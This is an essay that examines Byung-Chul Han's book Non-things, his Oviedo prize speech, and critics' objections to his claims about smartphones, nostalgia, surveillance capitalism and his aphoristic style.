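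That exception is large, because a Catholic confesses in secret to one person and leaves with absolution, while someone who posts about a divorce wants as many people as possible to read it and may check back to see who has. Comparing a like to an amen is also odd, because most likes go to posts such as a friend's holiday photograph and express nothing about the platform. Han could correctly reply that the platform records the click whatever the user meant, but this makes the like more useful to the company and doesn't make it an act of devotion.

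In an article on God in Han's work, Carrasco Schlatter quotes Han's recollection that he grew up next door to a Catholic church in Korea, was baptised Alberto and prayed the rosary every day. Han still thinks well of rituals, which he told ArtReview stabilise life by anchoring values in the body. He cited Pascal's advice that people who despair of their faith should go to mass and join in the prayers, since the outward motions will bring the faith back.

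So Han criticizes the phone for the same bodily habit that he admires in ritual. The difference must lie in what the habit serves, and the phone's resemblance to rosary beads can't show what that is. People reach just as automatically for their glasses or a cigarette. To show that the habit supports domination, Han has to say who is dominating whom and how the habit helps.

Han describes companies such as Google and Facebook as the new feudal lords. Users work their land by searching and posting, and the companies harvest the data. Users don't rebel, because no one gives them orders. Older regimes worked by command and prohibition, so people could feel the constraint and resent it. The neoliberal regime, Han's term for a market order in which people push themselves to perform, is "seductive and permissive". It encourages people to share their opinions, needs and preferences, and makes them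 dependent instead of obedient. Han illustrates this with Kafka's aphorism about an animal that takes the whip from its master and whips itself to become master.

Han also writes that constant reachability is not fundamentally different from servitude. In his harshest phrase, he calls the phone a mobile labour camp in which people imprison themselves voluntarily. Prisoners in real labour camps are held against their will and can't leave. Even as a metaphor, the phrase fits only some cases. Someone who checks work messages at midnight out of ambition may be exploiting himself, but someone who does it because a manager expects a reply is obeying an order.

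Han uses the same idea against Shoshana Zuboff, who ends *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* with an appeal to collective resistance. She recalls that the Berlin Wall fell mainly because East Berliners decided they had had enough. Han considers this romantic because East Germans could rise against a state that suppressed their freedom, whereas today's users are too intoxicated with communication to say "enough". He thinks Zuboff overlooks the truth in the artist Jenny Holzer's slogan "Protect me from what I want".

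But someone who asks for protection has already noticed the danger. People do ask for protection, and some get it. Since December 2025 Australia has required the major social media platforms to keep under-16s from holding accounts, and the people in the 2025 trial volunteered to have the internet on their phones blocked. Many of them couldn't stick to it, which is good evidence of the dependence Han describes but does little to show that they mistake it for freedom.

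### The Oviedo speech

When Han accepted the Princess of Asturias Award for Communication and Humanities in Oviedo in October 2025, he said that he was not against smartphones. In the speech, quoted at length in La Nación's *Byung-Chul Han, al recibir el Premio Princesa de Asturias* (2025), he said that a smartphone can be a very useful tool and that there would be no problem if people used it as one. In reality, he argued, people have become the smartphone's instruments. He said much the same about artificial intelligence, which he thinks can serve good ends but could also enslave the people who made it.

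This sounds milder than a mobile labour camp, but much of it is already in the book. Han writes there that the infosphere gives people more freedom but also exposes them to more control, and the line about the phone using its user appears almost word for word. He also keeps the idea of availability. In another passage of the speech, quoted by the Princess of Asturias Foundation, he compares the world to "a gigantic warehouse where everything becomes consumable", which is close to Heidegger's picture of a world that people see only as stock.

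The suggestion that people could simply use the phone as an instrument is harder to reconcile with the book. Heidegger thought that calling technology an instrument was correct but missed what mattered, because enframing is a way of seeing the world that careful use doesn't remove. Han follows him in the smartphone chapter, where the screen and camera turn the world into available images whatever the user intends. On this view, even a disciplined user has the problem, whereas the speech implies that it comes from how people use phones and how companies design them, both of which could change.

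Han also told his audience in Oviedo that politics should control and regulate technological development instead of trailing behind it. He repeated in Barcelona in November 2026 that technology without political control and ethics could enslave people, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Filozof Byung-Chul Han'a İspanya'daki Ramon Llull Üniversitesince fahri doktora verildi*, a report on his honorary doctorate from Ramon Llull University. This departs further from the book than his kind words about smartphones do, because people who can regulate a regime can also resist it, and in 2021 he had told Zuboff that no such resistance would form.

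## How was the book received, and do the objections hold?

Han had many readers long before foundations and universities began to honour him. In his New Yorker profile *The Internet's New Favorite Philosopher* (2024), Kyle Chayka reports that Han has shunned interviews. John Thompson of Polity told Chayka that demand for the books had grown largely by word of mouth, without the usual major reviews. According to *Why Is Digital Freedom Making Us Exhausted and Sad?* in the New Atlantis, Han's American readers are mostly outside universities. *Non-things* found admirers in the art world, in conservative and Christian magazines and among Spanish-language readers, though they didn't all admire the same thing.

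### Who took the book up

ArtReview's critic begins with a silver art-deco teapot the critic had owned for twenty years. After dropping and denting it, the critic lost sleep until a silversmith promised to repair it. The critic thinks Han appeals to artists because he carves words until they almost become objects, and that philosophers snub him because their discipline prizes complexity. Han told ArtReview that more artists than philosophers read him, because philosophers have lost interest in the present. He would entrust art, not philosophy, with developing a new way of life.

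This welcome is generous, because Han criticizes contemporary artists harshly. In his review *Byung-Chul Han. No-cosas. Quiebras del mundo de hoy*, the Chilean reviewer Alejandro Ramírez Figueroa quotes Han's complaint that art now wants to instruct people instead of seducing them. Nowak (2026) objects to a related claim, that art is moving away from the artwork as a thing, in a Polish journal article on the book, *„Czas rzeczy minął”. Byung-Chul Han o odrzeczowieniu świata*. He says that many artists work with physical objects, and names the American installation artist Mark Dion.

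Conservatives approve of Han's respect for tradition. Omolesky calls *Non-things* arguably Han's finest collection, even though Han criticises capitalism and the review appears in a magazine whose subscription slogan is "Be a Free Market Loving Patriot". *Therapy Notes for a Borderless Culture*, a Law & Liberty piece on Han's earlier book *The Disappearance of Rituals*, finds in his work the idea that human nature is broad but fixed. Salvo's reviewer, a Lutheran vicar who also makes furniture, takes from *Non-things* a call to practise hospitality and start families. Steven Knepper's *Red Dragonflies*, a Catholic essay in The Lamp on several of Han's books, values his defence of contemplation but finds him coy about whether he wants anyone to take up the religious practices he praises.

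Whyman sees a different sort of conservatism, closer to that of Adorno, who resisted what people called progress because he hoped for a better world. Whyman credits Han with describing an alienation that people who work, date and watch films through a screen already dimly feel.

In Spain, *Guía de lectura de Byung-Chul Han* (Moreno, 2025), a guide from the think tank of the right-wing party Vox, quotes Han as saying that most of his readers are in Catholic countries. In *No-cosas*, Moleón Viana (2021) praises the clarity of Han's book and suggests that people might find some peace in particular things, such as a geranium on the windowsill. But he also writes that, in the world of non-things, having defeats being. This is nearly the opposite of Han's view that Fromm's complaint about having is out of date.

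### Is Han nostalgic?

When ArtReview asked Han how he responds to accusations of nostalgia, he said he did not want to praise old, beautiful objects, which would be "very unphilosophical". He argues that a chair and a table steady people by staying the same. His reply holds logically, because a table bought last month could steady its owner for the next thirty years.

Han's examples make the answer harder to believe. They include a 1950s jukebox, an old silver watch and analogue photographs, and he says that things get a soul only through long use. Omolesky responds by describing his own 1960s Czech watch, his fountain pen and his signed first edition of a French novel, which is a fair reading of Han. May (2023), in *Review of Byung-Chul Han's Non-Things Upheaval in the Lifeworld*, likewise takes the book as a call to "re-romanticize" people's relationship to the world. Han told ArtReview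 he was a realist, not a romantic, but in *Vita Contemplativa*, published two books after *Non-things*, he defended the Romantic longing for a connection with nature and the universe, as Knepper points out.

The charge matters most for Han's claim that people have lost their former attachments. ArtReview's interviewer observed that people still own objects they don't want to throw away, and asked what had changed. Han said he didn't know whether people who spend all their time looking at smartphones still have or need such objects. His answer leaves the historical claim without support, and the ArtReview critic with the dented teapot is a counterexample.

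Knepper has a better reply. He describes watching the sun set over the Blue Ridge Mountains while waiting outside his daughters' dance studio. Soon he feels an itch to check his phone, though he is expecting nothing important, and he gives in. Han could use this example to argue that something is going wrong now, without claiming that earlier generations were more attentive. But he would then have to give up the idea that an age of things has ended.

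### Didn't people say this about print and television?

ArtReview also asked whether Han was catastrophising, since people had made similar complaints about the printing press, newspapers and television. Han replied that he was doing phenomenology, describing how people experience the world today, and that "philosophy is truth-speaking". But the earlier critics also thought they were telling the truth, so his answer doesn't explain why anyone should believe the warning this time.

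Omolesky unintentionally makes the difficulty worse. He lists the sociologist Georg Simmel, Heidegger and the historian Johan Huizinga as forerunners who warned about the pace and insubstantiality of modern life. Writing about modern physics in 1935, Huizinga imagined the layman longing for the "comfortably tangible reality of older days". If tangible reality was already a thing of the past in 1935, Han can't easily blame its loss on digital technology.

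Still, people can repeat a warning for centuries and be partly right each time. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells a story in which a king warns that writing will make people forgetful. Writing probably did make people worse at reciting long poems from memory, but most people would say the gains far outweighed the loss. Han's warning should therefore be judged by whether people lose more than they gain in the shift from objects to information, and he spends little time on what they gain.

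Han could also say that newspapers never recorded which articles readers finished and never buzzed to bring them back. This is a good reply, and it follows from his own account of infomats. But it supports only a much narrower alarm about devices that monitor and prompt people, not one about information in general, which newspapers also supplied in quantity.

### Whose life is he describing?

Han gave the ArtReview interview in Rome. The interviewer remarked that life there happens on the streets and that meals with friends and family matter, and asked whether Han's complaints about isolation applied only to certain groups. Han replied by asking what the point of meeting was if people mostly looked at their smartphones, and said that Rome was no different from New York or Seoul in this respect. He then described cycling around the city's churches and feeling lifted off the floor beneath the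 dome of one of them. Neither remark answers the question, and the first only repeats his generalisation.

Han does overgeneralise. Nowak disputes his claim that all digital communication aims at entertainment, pointing out that much of it consists of professional messages, data and specialist advice. Nowak also objects to Han's constant "we". It suggests a community of thinking, feeling people caught in the same crisis, but Han never says who belongs to it.

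Knepper reports that Han's critics most often accuse him of exaggerating the shift from "should" to "can", that is, from a society that gives orders to one that tempts people with possibilities. Knepper defends Han with the example of the sunset, stressing that his own boss won't fire him for ignoring his inbox that evening. But a courier waiting on the same pavement for the next delivery might not have that choice.

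The best evidence for Han here is that Twenge and colleagues found teenage loneliness rising across many countries, which suggests that his account applies beyond Berlin intellectuals.

### Who profits?

The Battleground's *Alienated by Technology* makes a more damaging complaint. Its reviewer argues that information technology is an economic event, and that Han describes the harm to users at length but says too little about what the technology does for its owners. Han therefore blames smartphone users for their own alienation. *Un discurso de la autoexplotación voluntaria* (2017), an Argentine article on his earlier work, similarly accuses him of using the ideas of freedom and the political subject to moralise.

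This is a little unfair, since Han compares Google and Facebook to feudal lords and says that companies load their products with emotions to sell them. But he doesn't examine how Google and Facebook make decisions or what else they could have done. Nowak finds the same gap in Han's view of history, in which rituals disappear and art loses its material form without anyone in particular causing it. He contrasts Han with the philosopher Charles Taylor, who thinks individuals change their culture as well as being products of it.

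Han's answer is that people today exploit themselves without a master, as he told ArtReview while explaining his earlier books. This doesn't meet the objection, because his critics are asking who gets the money, not who gives orders. A person can drive himself to exhaustion while someone else collects the proceeds.

In a footnote, Nowak discusses planned obsolescence, the practice of making products that soon break or go out of fashion. Buyers find it harder to become attached to a thing they know won't last, and it can't become a keepsake or an heirloom. Planned obsolescence would produce the piles of unloved goods that Han describes even without the smartphone. It is a serious rival to his explanation, and it suggests a remedy that involves manufacturers and repair laws rather than the stillness he recommends.

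Nowak complains that all of Han's remedies are for individuals, and compares them to the psychologist Jordan Peterson's advice to change yourself if you can't change the world. Worse, Han thinks these same individuals are powerless. Knepper denies that the books are self-help, because Han urges people to forget themselves and attend to others. This defence clears Han of encouraging selfishness, but a father who listens better to his daughters doesn't change how companies design their apps. Han's call in Oviedo for political control of technology is a better reply to Nowak, although he made it four years after the book.

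### The haiku effect

Even friendly reviewers wish Han would argue more. Salvo's critic complains that he "drops bombs" and leaves readers to deal with the debris, and wants longer books that show how he reached his conclusions. Han defended his brevity to ArtReview by asking why anyone would write a thousand pages when a few words can enlighten the world, and he quoted two haiku by Bashō. He says he uses the same effect: "I say: It-is-so." In the English interview he calls this an "evidence effect". The German word was presumably *Evidenz*, which means self-evidence, so he means making something obvious rather than proving it.

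The comparison with haiku works for part of the book. In a Bashō poem that Han quotes, snow falls and even the daffodil leaves bend. Bashō reports something small that he saw, and readers can recognise it without an argument. Han's pages on starting up his jukebox work the same way. But his claim that "effectiveness replaces truth" needs an argument, because it is about a whole society and could well be false.

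Two harsher critics think Han's style is part of the problem he describes. In *Signifying Nothing*, an attack in the Mars Review of Books on three of Han's other books, Daniel Miller describes them as hybrids of books and screens that recycle a few themes. Miller has political grievances, among them Han's silence about mass migration, but Nowak, who doesn't write as a partisan, agrees with him about the style. He says Han's aphorisms compete for attention with posts on Instagram and TikTok, and concludes that Han wants to be popular.

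Readers can't determine Han's motives from the length of his sentences, and Adorno and Nietzsche also wrote aphorisms. The repetition is also easier to defend than it looks. ArtReview's critic thinks the recurring phrases work as anchors, and Han believes that people form ties through repetition. By Luhmann's definition, a passage that readers already know from an earlier book contains no information, a description Han might welcome because he criticizes the shift from objects to information.

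The missing steps are still a weakness. Moleón Viana praised the book for its clarity but got its view of Fromm backwards. Readers who have only the conclusions can easily fit them to what they already believe, which may be one reason people with such different politics enjoy Han.

### Things, objects and choice

Han builds the book on pairs of opposites, and some academic reviewers doubt that he draws the main distinction, between things and non-things, correctly. Riccardo Bianco, in *Byung-Chul Han, Le non cose*, objects that Han treats "thing" and "object" as synonyms, although Heidegger did not. As Bianco reads Heidegger, something becomes a thing only when a person takes it up in a project and cares for it. Otherwise it remains a mere object, however solid. Bianco therefore suspects that whether people choose how to live or drift along with everyone else matters more than what they hold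 in their hands.

Bianco's solution handles the awkward cases better than Han's does. It treats an unread paperback as just an object and allows a dead parent's old phone to be a thing. But it also removes most of Han's case against the technology, since any device could be a thing if its owner cared enough about it. Han could plausibly reply that some devices make such care much harder, but that would make his distinction between things and non-things a matter of degree.

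Ramírez Figueroa asks whether Han can separate information so sharply from human affairs, given that people make it. His partial answer is that information is a problem because people produce it and it affects their lives. He also asks why things hardly appear in the chapter on artificial intelligence, but he offers no answer. The chapter reads to him as if it had been inserted from elsewhere.

Nowak finds another conflict among Han's remedies. Han accepts Heidegger's idea that the world opens up to people as they handle things, but he also says that things come into view only when people stop acting and look, as the painter Cézanne did. Han didn't need the "only" that creates this conflict, because someone can use a jug at breakfast and contemplate it in the evening.

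### Philosopher or bestseller?

Baier, reviewing *The Crisis of Narration* in *Als wir noch unter Bäumen saßen …*, says that Han wrote it for the interested public and that it offers scholars of narrative hardly anything new. Pibernat Vila (2023), reviewing *Infocracy* in *La engañosa idea de la infocracia*, calls Han a mass literary phenomenon and takes his sales as a sign of how eager people are to understand what digital technology has changed.

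Han received the Princess of Asturias Award for Communication and Humanities for his work as a whole. In its statement, published in the Princess of Asturias Foundation's *Byung-Chul Han 2025 Princess of Asturias Award for Communication and Humanities* (2025), the jury praised his brilliance in interpreting the challenges of technological society and his ability to communicate new ideas precisely and directly, without mentioning a specific book. The foundation's press release lists *Non-things* among his notable works and mentions his interest in people's affection for material things. The prize is good evidence that Han communicates well, but not that this book's argument is sound.

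A few weeks after the ceremony, Nicolás Mavrakis, who wrote the book *Byung-Chul Han y lo político* (2021), defended Han in *Byung-Chul Han: ¿simple best seller o filósofo clave?*, published in La Nación. Mavrakis argues that Han seems obvious only because so many commentators have repeated his ideas without naming him. He compares them to Salieri, Mozart's jealous rival in legend, and thinks they call Han's philosophy light out of envy. He is also impatient with people who expect a thinker to offer solutions before questions.

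Envy may explain why someone makes a criticism, but it doesn't affect whether the criticism is right. It also doesn't explain Nowak's criticism, which comes from someone who agrees with much of Han's diagnosis and credits him with observing the new media closely. The point about imitators is better. Chayka notes that Han published *The Burnout Society* in 2010, nearly a decade before Anne Helen Petersen's work on "millennial burnout". A reader who comes to Han's book now may well find it familiar for that reason. The same defence is weaker for *Non-things*, because Han took its central idea from Flusser.
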